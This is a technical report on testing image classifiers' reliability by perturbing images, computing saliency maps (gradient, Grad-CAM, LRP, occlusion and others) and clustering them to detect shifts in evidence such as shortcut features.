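# Clustering saliency maps across image perturbations to test how reliable a vision model is

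## What the method is and the ideas it rests on

Clustering saliency maps across image perturbations tests whether an image classifier keeps using the same evidence when the light is poor or the lens is out of focus. An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The tester alters images in controlled ways, makes a saliency map for each version showing which parts of the picture the model's output depended on, and groups similar maps.

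Suppose a classifier receives sharp, blurred and darkened versions of a photograph of a horse beside a fence, and correctly outputs "horse" for all three. A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each region of an image mattered to one output of the model, usually drawn as a coloured overlay. For the sharp version, the high scores lie on the horse's head and legs. For the blurred version, they spread a little but stay on the animal. For the darkened version, they lie on the fence. If that last map is right, the model relied on the fence to classify the darkened photograph, which will not help it recognise a horse in an open field at dusk.

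The full procedure does this for many images at once, in five steps.

1. Perturb. Make altered copies of each test image (blurred, darkened, rotated, with an object added) at chosen severities, and keep the original.
2. Predict. Run every version through the model and record the class and its score.
3. Explain. Compute a saliency map for every version, always with the same saliency method.
4. Group. Undo any movement of the image content, so that the map of a rotated photograph turns back upright, and let a clustering algorithm put similar maps together without using any labels.
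5. Interpret. Look at typical maps from each cluster, describe them ("animal", "fence", "nothing in particular"), and check which images changed cluster under perturbation and whether their predictions went wrong.

The third step requires choosing a target class, the one class whose score the saliency map explains. This choice matters because a perturbation can change the class that the model predicts. *Uncertainty in AI* (2023) gives an example in which the map covered the entire cat in the original photograph but only part of its body in the perturbed version, for which the model output "bucket". Maps for "cat" and "bucket" explain different scores even on the same image, so a tester who wants to isolate the effect of the perturbation has to keep the target class fixed.

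Accuracy under perturbation, the standard measure, is the share of altered images that the model still classifies correctly. It doesn't show whether the model recognises a horse by its head or by the fence, or why accuracy drops. Saliency maps can sometimes suggest the cause of a drop. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that, as noise increased, the maps of two detectors of faked images scattered into background static at noise levels of 0.3 to 0.5, and that the same detectors produced false negatives at 0.4.

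Clustering shows which group an altered image's map moves to, whereas comparing that map directly with the original's gives only a distance. For example, if the maps for 60 of 200 darkened horse images leave the "animal" cluster and 55 of those move to the "fence" cluster, the tester knows what to investigate. An average distance over the same 200 pairs would not reveal that shift.

### Four ways to compute a saliency map

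Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, sort saliency methods by mechanism. Backpropagation methods, such as plain gradient, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, carry some quantity from the output back through the network, so they need access to its internals. Perturbation-based methods, such as occlusion, change the input and record what happens to the output, so they work on any model that one can run. In the formulas below, $x$ is the image and $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for target class $c$, normally the raw score before conversion to a probability.

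The plain gradient is the oldest of the four. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that simply multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. For pixel $(i,j)$ with colour channels $k$ the map is

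$$M_{ij}=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|.$$

This yields one value per pixel and takes a single backward pass. The maps are usually noisy, as Li and colleagues remark. They can also understate a pixel's importance, because they measure how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Once the score has levelled off, this derivative can be near zero even for a pixel on which the prediction depends heavily.

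Grad-CAM works further up the network. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, small grids whose cells respond to patterns at roughly corresponding places in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and give each one a weight, the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells:

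$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

ReLU sets every negative value to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Take two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their activations are 2 and 1 gets $1.0-0.2=0.8$. A cell with activations 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues want only the features that raise the target class, and they expect negative cells to belong to other classes in the picture. When they left ReLU out, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. But ReLU can hide the effect of a perturbation. If darkening the image adds evidence *against* "horse" in a cell that was already at zero, the map does not change there.

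Grad-CAM produces coarse maps. On VGG, a widely used network that takes 224 × 224 pixel images, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16 × 16 pixel square. Grad-CAM also needs little compute, with one forward pass and a partial backward pass per image. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, *Robust Deepfake Detection* prefers Score-CAM, a related method that doesn't use gradients, arguing that gradient-based maps are often noisy in such models.

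Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, state its conservation rule: the relevance values $R_p$ of all the input pixels add up to the output,

$$\sum_p R_p=f_c(x).$$

To get there, LRP starts with the whole score at the output and hands it down layer by layer. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ shares it among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$ to its activation:

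$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The shares always add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The resulting map has the same resolution as the input and takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. Its sum changes in proportion to the score, so a blur that halves the "horse" score also halves the sum, even if every pixel keeps its share. This is one reason to rescale maps before comparing them, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, includes a normalisation step before clustering.

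Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image whose patch $k$ is covered, and $N_p$ for the set of patches that include pixel $p$,

$$M_p=\frac{1}{|N_p|}\sum_{k\in N_p}\big[f_c(x)-f_c(x^{(k)})\big].$$

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) computes occlusion maps with a 5 × 5 window that moves one pixel at a time, and uses the predicted probability of the correct class as the score. The size and spacing of the patches determine the map's resolution, and each patch requires another run of the model. *Seeing Why* (2026), a paper on quantum and optical classifiers, deleted pixels one at a time, which took 1,024 extra runs per picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their own maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

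Testing a thousand photographs, each in its original form and under five perturbations at three severities, requires 16,000 saliency maps. Grad-CAM can produce them with 16,000 forward passes and as many partial backward passes. Occlusion, at 1,024 runs of the model per map, needs about 16 million runs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is another common choice that treats the model as a black box. It hides random combinations of image segments, runs the model on each altered image, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the segments' importance scores.

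The method described here perturbs an image to compare the saliency maps of the different versions. Occlusion and LIME also perturb images, but they cover patches of one fixed picture to find out what matters in it, which produces a single map. When occlusion is the saliency method, the tester darkens the photograph once, and occlusion then covers patch after patch of the darkened photograph to make its map.

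The nesting can also cause problems. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, the covering operation mostly amounts to setting darker-than-average pixels to the mean colour. It would alter more pixels per patch in a darkened photograph than in the original, so part of the difference between the two maps would come from the cover rather than the model.

### Model reliability, map stability and faithfulness

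Model reliability is whether a model keeps giving correct answers for valid reasons when conditions change. Map stability is how little the saliency map changes under a perturbation, after any movement of the image content has been undone. Faithfulness is whether the map correctly reports what the model's output depended on. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same terms. A tester who measures map stability to learn about model reliability has to rely on the maps being faithful, but any one of the three properties can fail while the other two hold.

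An unreliable model can have stable, faithful saliency maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that scored well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For certain horse pictures, its maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures have a source tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the "horse" decision, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse", so the maps correctly showed that the classifier relied on the tag. The maps would probably be stable too, since darkening a photograph does not move the tag.

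A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to it, is called a shortcut or a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. A tester who treated stable saliency maps as proof that a model is reliable would pass this classifier.

A reliable model's saliency map can change for good reason. A network may recognise some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, as Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate. If fog covers one ship's sails and the network relies on the bow instead, but still outputs "ship", its answer is correct and its evidence is valid. A faithful map has to change in this case, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

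A saliency map can be stable without being faithful if it never depended on the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) included constant maps, identical for every image, as controls in a benchmark of saliency methods. On a measure of how much a map changes under slight input noise, the controls scored 0.00, against 0.91 to 1.09 for three gradient-based methods. Constant maps would get this score whether the model was excellent or useless. Experiments reviewed in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) suggest that real saliency methods can also depend little on the model, since most gave similar-looking maps for a properly trained network and one trained on random labels.

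Researchers also use the stability of saliency maps to judge both the saliency method and the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls this stability "consistency" and treats it as a desirable property of the saliency method, the first thing to check before trusting an explanation. If a map changes sharply under slight noise, this interpretation faults the map, while a robustness tester would suspect the model. Both interpretations are legitimate, and the stability score alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

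### Where the two halves come from

The clustering part of the method dates from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the LRP maps of a whole dataset. It showed that one of the classifier's strategies for recognising horses was to use the source tag. Grouping was partly meant to save labour, since *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that without it somebody would have to go through a large number of maps by hand before ruling out an invalid strategy. A year after SpRAy, *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) applied the idea only to images the model got wrong, on the expectation that images which fail for the same reason have similar maps.

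The practice of comparing saliency maps across perturbations developed separately, in research on how stable explanations are. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (Tetkova, 2023) compares maps before and after routine image changes, and *AtomEx* (2026) measures how much the highlighted regions overlap across perturbations that don't change the model's decision. A guide to the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) shows how to perturb images systematically and measure the change in their saliency maps. However, NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation* opens by stating that the link between saliency maps and natural robustness "is currently unclear".

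Ten searches up to December 2026, eight on a preprint server and two on the open web, found no paper that follows one image's saliency map from cluster to cluster as the image degrades. The searches may have missed work that uses other names for the method.

Several papers use similar methods. *What made you do this?* (2018) uses small sets of pixels that are enough on their own for a confident prediction. It clusters these sets for handwritten digits, and separately shows that they change drastically when an adversarial alteration makes a model classify a 9 as a 4. *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction* (2023) judges predictions about cauliflowers by the cluster their saliency map falls into, but appears to use unaltered photographs. *HOLE* (2025) tracks clusters as images are increasingly corrupted, and found that 33 groups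 on clean images broke up into 128 under the strongest noise. However, it clusters the network's internal activations rather than saliency maps.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest match. They took images that six driving-related networks had handled correctly and altered them with nine known causes of failure, including blur, darkness, noise and a hand in front of the face. Then they tested 99 ways of clustering the failures, some of which group saliency maps made with LRP. But they clustered only the failing images, so no altered image was grouped with its original, and the data would have excluded a darkened picture of a horse that the model still classified correctly by relying on the fence.

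## Choosing the perturbations and the expected change in the map

Before altering any images, the tester has to decide which alterations to make and how a sound model's saliency map should change in response to each. The high scores should move 20 pixels to the right if the horse does, but the same shift after only a change in brightness means something is wrong.

### What makes a set of perturbations systematic

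Researchers have tested vision models on standard lists of image corruptions since at least 2019. That year, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a benchmark of common corruptions, and Michaelis and colleagues made one for driving scenes (*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

A set of perturbations is systematic if another tester could rebuild it exactly. Each perturbation needs a name, a parameter that controls its severity, and a list of values for that parameter. The release notes for NRTK's *v1.0.0* list 27 "perturbers", functions that each alter an image in one way. Twelve are photometric (such as blur, noise and brightness), eight simulate camera optics, four are geometric, two add haze or water droplets, and an experimental one uses a generative model. A "factory" produces a series of perturbers with stepped values. OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* explains that a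 brightness factor of 0.5, for example, halves the brightness of the image.

The perturbations should match the conditions the model will meet. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* pairs real hazards with perturbers, such as fog with haze, a vibrating camera mount with jitter, and rain on the lens with droplets. Some hazards on the page have no perturber of their own, including shadows and "burned-in metadata" (text that the camera writes over the pixels). That text resembles the source tag on the horse photographs, so a tester who worries about such shortcuts may have to write a perturbation for it.

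There are two ways to set the severities. One is to fix the parameter, for example by using a blur that averages over windows of 5, 11 and 21 pixels. Every model is then tested on the same images, but a 5-pixel blur is barely visible in a large photograph and severely degrades a 32-pixel thumbnail. The other is to increase each perturbation until it has a chosen effect on the model. Tetkova and her co-author Lars Kai Hansen chose each range so that at one end the probability of the target class had dropped by at least 10% on average. This makes blur and rotation roughly comparable for one model. However, a more robust model is then tested on more heavily perturbed images, so fixed parameters are better for comparing two models.

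Applying one perturbation at a time makes the results easier to interpret. With three perturbations at five severities each, this gives 15 altered copies of an image, while testing every combination gives $6^3-1=215$. If the map changes in a copy that is blurred, dark and rotated, the tester can't tell which alteration was responsible.

However, real conditions can combine perturbations, as when dusk brings both darkness and sensor noise. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) warns that applying blur and then noise may not reproduce the way the two interact in a camera. It also calls the perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative", and in February 2026 Kitware, the company behind NRTK, was still comparing them with real degraded images. A saliency map that holds up under simulated fog is therefore only weak evidence that it would hold up in real fog.

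The last requirement is that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a shift in hue can make a ripe tomato look unripe. Someone has to look at a sample of the images at the highest severity, because if a person can no longer find the labeled object, there is no correct map to expect.

### What the map should do

Write $E(x)$ for the saliency map of image $x$, with the target class held fixed, and $g$ for a perturbation. The map is invariant under $g$ if it stays the same, and equivariant if it moves in the same way as the image content:

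$$E(g(x))=E(x)\quad\text{(invariance)},\qquad E(g(x))=g(E(x))\quad\text{(equivariance)}.$$

Which of the two to expect depends on the perturbation.

| Group | Examples | Expected map if the model keeps using the same evidence | When to drop the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photometric | blur, noise, brightness | invariant | the change erases the evidence, or colour is part of it |
| Geometric | shift, rotation, scaling | equivariant | the evidence leaves the frame, or orientation decides the label |
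| Content | covered region, added object, new background | unchanged where the picture is unchanged, near zero on irrelevant new material | the cover hides the evidence, or the new material is valid evidence |

The case for equivariance has a mathematical basis. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start from a model whose output does not change under a set of reversible transformations, and argue that a faithful saliency map then has to move with the input. For the plain gradient a few lines of calculus are enough. A shift that wraps around the edges only reorders pixels, so a permutation matrix $P$ represents it. If $f_c(Px)=f_c(x)$ for every image $x$, differentiating both sides gives

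$$P^{\top}\nabla f_c(Px)=\nabla f_c(x),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \nabla f_c(Px)=P\,\nabla f_c(x),$$

because the transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse. The gradient at the shifted image is the shifted gradient.

The same calculation for brightness introduces a scale factor. If $f_c(ax)=f_c(x)$ for every image and every brightness factor $a$, then $\nabla f_c(ax)=\tfrac{1}{a}\nabla f_c(x)$. Halving the brightness doubles every gradient but doesn't change the pattern, so the map is invariant only after rescaling.

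These derivations assume that the perturbation leaves the score unchanged for every image. A real classifier that outputs "horse" for two versions of a photograph meets a much weaker condition, since its score may have changed and may have a different gradient at the second version. The map can therefore change even when the label doesn't and the gradient is computed correctly. The derivations don't cover blur, because it destroys detail irreversibly. Expecting invariance under mild blur is reasonable, but no theorem guarantees it.

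Crabbé and van der Schaar score equivariance as the average similarity between the map that appears and the map that should appear, over all transformations in a set $G$:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big[E(g(x)),\,g(E(x))\big].$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, each treated as a list of numbers. Suppose a strip of four cells has the map (0, 3, 4, 0) and the image moves one cell to the right, so the expected map is (0, 0, 3, 4). A map that moves with the image scores 1, but one that stays put still scores $12/25=0.48$ because the old and new positions overlap. Small shifts therefore inflate the score of a map that fails to move, and the tester should include some shifts large enough to move the object completely out of its old position.

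The saliency method itself can also break equivariance. In an example from Crabbé and van der Schaar, an invariant model gives a T-shirt image exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, but the map from Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based method, visibly changes. For methods that compare the image with a baseline image, equivariance is guaranteed only for certain baselines. An all-black baseline is safe for shifts because shifting it doesn't change it. Each Grad-CAM cell on VGG covers 16 pixels, so shifts in multiples of 16 pixels avoid an error caused only by the map's grid.

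After undoing a geometric change, the tester compares the maps only over the area both images share. Tetkova and Hansen filled the empty margins with black, and in a preliminary test other fillings made a negligible difference.

When a perturbation changes the content of an image, the maps should be compared only on the pixels that stayed the same. Suppose the fence beside the horse is replaced with a hedge. If the model relies on the horse, saliency on the horse should hold steady and the hedge should get almost none. If saliency on the horse stays low and the model's "horse" score collapses, the model was probably relying on the fence. Rescaling every map to sum to 1 can mislead here. If an added object takes 0.3 of the total, each pixel of the horse loses 30% of its share even if its raw saliency never changed. Rescaling over only the unchanged pixels is safer.

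Neither equation should hold when the perturbation hides the evidence, as when Attaoui and colleagues added a hand in front of the face in some of their images. Less obviously, a strong blur can erase the texture of an animal's coat and force even a sound model to switch to the outline.

### Maps usually change more than predictions

Tetkova and Hansen tested these expectations in 2023. They took 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and kept those that each network classified correctly, which left 391 for their main network, a ResNet50. They changed the photographs' brightness, hue and saturation, expecting invariance, and rotated, scaled and shifted them, expecting equivariance. At evenly spaced severities, they recorded the probability of the target class and the correlation between the altered image's map and the expected map.

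Each of the two quantities, plotted against severity, gives a curve. They moved each curve so that it equals 1 for the unaltered image, took the area beneath it as a share of the largest possible area, and divided the share for the maps by the share for the probabilities. If the maps keep 0.45 and the probabilities 0.9, the ratio is 0.5. Below 1, the maps are less stable than the predictions. These are the ratios for four of the eight saliency methods:

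| Saliency method | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | Brightness | Saturation | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.246 | 0.122 | 0.468 | 0.354 | 0.442 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.229 | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.636 |
| LRP (EpsilonPlusFlat) | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.834 | 0.923 | 1.038 | 1.053 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 1.005 | 0.994 | 1.028 |

Integrated gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline picture to the image, Guided Backprop is a modified gradient, and EpsilonPlusFlat is a version of LRP that uses different sharing rules for different layers. Across all eight methods and six perturbations, 42 of the 48 ratios are below 1, and the six exceptions all involve photometric perturbations. Tetkova and Hansen report similar tendencies for two other convolutional networks. Training with heavy augmentation (altered copies of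 the training images) made almost no difference to the stability of the maps.

One weakness of the ratio is that it treats a fall in correlation and an equal fall in probability as the same amount of damage, though they are different quantities. This doesn't affect the comparison between saliency methods. On the same network and the same rotated photographs, the ratio is 0.127 for the plain gradient and 0.796 for one version of LRP. So the choice of saliency method can affect the ratio more than the network's behavior does.

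Picking the most stable method would be a mistake, though. Guided Backprop has the highest ratio in four of the six columns, but it did poorly on a test of faithfulness in which the researchers blacked out the pixels it ranked highest. They cite earlier work reporting that it depends little on the model and partly reconstructs the image. A map that copies the photograph will turn when the photograph turns. All three versions of LRP did well on both stability and faithfulness.

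### Rewarding maps that change when they should

A metric from the same year tries to close that loophole. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, score a saliency method on two things. Consistency is the average similarity between the original map and the altered image's map, with any movement undone, over the cases where the model's output stays the same. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity over the cases where the output changes. To get more such cases, they also saved the model at intermediate points in its training and compared each early version's map with the map of the finished model. They measured similarity with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which combines the means, variances and covariance of two maps and equals 1 when they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean

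$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2\,CS}{C+S},$$

with $C$ for consistency and $S$ for sensitivity. A constant map has $C=1$ and $S=0$, so its score is 0. A method with $C=0.8$ and $S=0.5$ gets about 0.62.

They ran seven saliency methods on eight models and five datasets. The perturbations included blur, contrast, brightness, colour, shifts, rotations and flips. Grad-CAM had the best score in 65% of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. It averaged 64.66%, against 61.33% for integrated gradients and 57.94% for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM did badly on a dataset of bird species, where the differences between classes are small and its broad patches miss them. With a ResNet50, it scored 44.01% on that dataset, while integrated gradients scored 60.05%. According to the text, consistency fell and sensitivity rose as photometric changes grew stronger, but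 the figure's caption gives the opposite trend. Geometric changes had about the same effect at every magnitude.

COSE assumes that if the model's output hasn't changed, the model is still using the same evidence, which is what a robustness test is meant to check. If the model classifies the darkened horse correctly by the fence, a faithful map has to move to the fence, and the saliency method's COSE score drops as a result. The metric is useful for choosing a saliency method in advance, on images where the tester has other reasons to think that the evidence hasn't changed, but it can't be used to score the model.

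### Common corruptions and vision transformers in recent work

A small amount of work from 2025 and 2026 extends these tests to newer models and more natural image corruptions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that relatively few studies examine vision transformers under common corruptions, and those its authors know of measure only how much performance drops.

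In *Evaluating Explainability*, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration computed maps for a lesion detector on synthetic mammograms while varying the X-ray dose and rotating the images. The detector's accuracy remained stable, but the similarity between maps fluctuated notably. *CAMEO* (2026) reports an even milder test, using Grad-CAM maps for 3,000 skin images and noise too faint to see. The average SSIM between maps was 0.758, and it fell below 0.7 for 744 images, about a quarter of the total.

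If invisible noise alone lowers similarity to 0.76, as in the skin-image result, then a similarity of 0.75 under fog is almost no evidence that the fog itself changed the map. Every perturbation set should therefore include a barely perceptible change as a control, and the tester should count only the drop in similarity beyond what the control causes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses the same sort of drift to score the saliency method, with 1 for a map that doesn't change at all under small, non-adversarial noise.

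For vision transformers, *AtomEx* has the most detailed figures on ordinary image damage. It measures overlap, the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either, and includes only images for which the model's decision survived. These are results for pictures of beagles:

| Perturbation | Images kept, of 43 | Attention rollout | LeGrad | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
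| Noise 0.02 | 43 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Noise 0.05 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Brightness × 0.9 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 34 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A 10% cut in brightness barely changes most of these maps, while noise at the higher level halves Grad-CAM's overlap without changing any decisions. Compression changed the decision for nine of the 43 pictures, and the averages exclude those nine. A reliability test should keep them and report them separately, because they include the failures the test is meant to find.

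Attention rollout looks very steady in that table. It multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers, which record how strongly each patch of the image draws on the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks and also found rollout consistently stable, but poor at locating the object. Rollout's formula contains no class score, so the maps for "horse" and "fence" are identical, and their stability can't show that the evidence for "horse" stayed where it was.

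The same benchmark found that Grad-CAM and its relatives are not very robust on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Daroya and colleagues had found higher average COSE scores for transformers than for convolutional networks with every saliency method, including Grad-CAM. These results are compatible because Nishankar and colleagues measured how far a map can move under small changes to the input, while COSE averages over everyday alterations and also rewards change. Still, a tester should check a ranking of saliency methods from one architecture before applying it to another.

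Some evidence links changes in a model's saliency maps to its robustness. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), an ordinary vision transformer's map could move from a motorcycle to the road when the image shifted. The researchers then trained a model to keep its maps consistent under geometric transformations, and report that this also made it more robust to artificial corruptions. This fits the idea that models relying on consistent evidence give more consistent answers, but the result concerns training and doesn't show how well a changed map predicts that a given model will fail.

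### A working tool: NRTK with XAITK-Saliency

XAITK-Saliency, a companion toolkit to NRTK, computes saliency maps without access to a model's internals. NRTK's documentation has three worked examples that use both toolkits, and each makes a different comparison.

The oldest one does what the method in this report requires. It takes two pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny 32-pixel photographs, blurs them with windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and makes occlusion maps of a vision transformer with a 2 × 2 grey patch. The target is always the true class. The notebook then compares each blurred picture's map $M'$ with the clean picture's map $M$ in two ways. One is the correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns. The other is a normalised sum of squared differences,

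$$\mathrm{SSD}=\frac{\sum_p (M'_p-M_p)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_p M_p'^2\;\sum_p M_p^2}},$$

which is 0 for identical maps. SSD reacts to the overall strength of the map and correlation does not. If blur halves every score and leaves the pattern alone, the correlation stays at 1 while SSD rises to 0.5.

As the blur grew, the correlation between the ship's saliency map and its clean map fell from 0.50 to 0.36 and then to 0.05. The cat's correlation was already −0.09 at the mildest setting, so its map no longer resembled the original. NRTK's commentary describes the maps as increasingly dissimilar, but SSD fell between the first and second blur, from 2.57 to 2.14 for the cat and from 1.12 to 0.85 for the ship.

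This notebook contains the sentence calling the link between saliency maps and natural robustness "currently unclear". The NRTK's *Saliency Analysis with XAITK-Saliency* page now lists two newer guides instead, one for classification and one for object detection, and their overviews omit this caution. The guides are meant to show how the features a model focuses on change under perturbation, but their evidence doesn't settle the question of the link.

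The classification guide works through these steps:

1. Load 27 satellite pictures from the EuroSAT collection and a ConvNeXt network trained to sort them into ten kinds of land.
2. Blur them with windows of 1, 5, 11, 15 and 21 pixels, and separately turn 0 to 20% of the pixels white ("salt noise").
3. Plot accuracy against severity.
4. Make saliency maps with RISE, which covers random parts of the picture with 200 different masks and works out from the resulting scores which parts matter.
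5. Print SSD, correlation and entropy, a measure of how spread out the map is.

In this guide, SSD compares the map for the true class with the map for the predicted class on the same altered picture. A 1-pixel window leaves the image unchanged, so comparing its map with the clean map would give an SSD of 0, but the printed value is 0.155. SSD therefore measures how much the two class maps differ for one picture, not how stable a map is when the picture is altered.

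The values also differ between versions of the guide, for the same example picture and the same random seed:

| Blur window (pixels) | 1 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD in version 1.0.0 | 0.078 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.264 | 0.288 |
| SSD in the current guide | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.110 | 0.117 |

The difference grows with the blur in version 1.0.0 of the guide but not in the current version, though NRTK's accompanying text still describes a rise. One possible cause is that the guide makes its masks in four parallel threads, which OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* notes can make results differ slightly from run to run. Another is a change in the image-processing software, announced in a warning in the NRTK 1.0.0 guide. The two versions' values for the *unblurred* picture differ by a factor of two, so a trend in a single picture is weak evidence. Computing the clean map several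 times with different random masks would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

The object detection guide compares the brightest part of each map with a hand-drawn box around the object. Unlike the other two comparisons, this shows whether the evidence lies on the object. But it can miss a shift within the box, such as from a car's wheels to its roof.

A tester adapting the current classification guide to the method would fix one target class per image, compare every map with the clean image's map, as the older notebook does, and use many images instead of one. The guide already stores the maps needed for clustering, along with the altered images, labels and scores.

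## Turning saliency maps into clusters

Saliency maps can differ in target class, orientation or overall strength even when the model used the same evidence. A clustering algorithm will group maps by these differences unless the tester removes them first.

### Which class the maps should explain

The choice of target class becomes difficult when a perturbation changes the model's output. Suppose the model classifies the clean photograph of a horse as "dog" and the darkened one as "cow". The tester can then choose among three targets:

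- The predicted class is whatever the model outputs for each version. The clean map explains "dog" and the darkened map explains "cow", so each shows what drove that output, but the two aren't comparable.
- The original class is the output for the clean photograph. Both maps explain "dog", and comparing them shows whether the evidence for the first answer survived.
- The true class is the correct label. Both maps explain "horse" and show how much evidence for the right answer the model found.

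If the model classified the clean photograph correctly, the original class is also the true class.

A map for a class that the model did not output can still be informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave a picture of a shipwreck on land to the classifier that relied on source tags. The classifier had learned to recognise boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it output "aeroplane". The LRP map for "boat" showed strong evidence against that class, which explains why the classifier did not output the right answer. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a Grad-CAM map for "boat" could have been almost blank.

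The maps to be clustered should all follow the same rule for choosing which class to explain. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extends SpRAy to very large datasets with an algorithm that computes every map for one class of interest before grouping them. In a perturbation test, the equivalent is to use the original class for every version of an image. For images whose output changed, the tester can make a second set of maps for the new predicted class. These help to explain the wrong answers but should stay separate from the first set.

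It also helps to cluster one class of photographs at a time, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, because clustering photographs of horses and boats together might only separate horses from boats.

Wrong answers can be clustered without first sorting them by the model's output. HUDD, the tool described in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, clusters all of a network's failures together. For a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze, one cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network had labelled some of them "top centre" and others "top left" because none of its eight classes covered that direction. Sorting by output would have separated these failures even though they had the same cause.

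### Aligning, shrinking and rescaling the maps

The tester should undo rotations and shifts before shrinking the maps. In a map shrunk to a 20 × 20 grid, each cell covers about 11 pixels of the width of a 224-pixel image, so a 5-pixel shift is less than half a cell and hard to undo.

All the maps, including the clean one, also need the same crop before clustering, because the algorithm can otherwise group them by the shape of their empty margins. With shifts of up to 20 pixels in each direction, all versions share the central 184 × 184 pixels.

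Alignment undoes the tester's changes to a photograph, but it doesn't make different photographs match. If one horse stands on the left and another on the right, their maps can be far apart even if the model used the head both times. In the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed, even the source tag produced two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, probably because giving all the maps the same shape puts the tag in different places. The documentation for Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, a 2026 software version of the method, advises against using it when maps are very noisy or poorly aligned across samples.

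One way to avoid this problem is to cluster maps from a deeper layer of the network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that separate channels there tend to capture separate concepts, such as a texture or an object part. Adding up each channel's relevance over all positions would remove information about location. But people can't read such maps as pictures, so the tester still needs ordinary maps to interpret the clusters.

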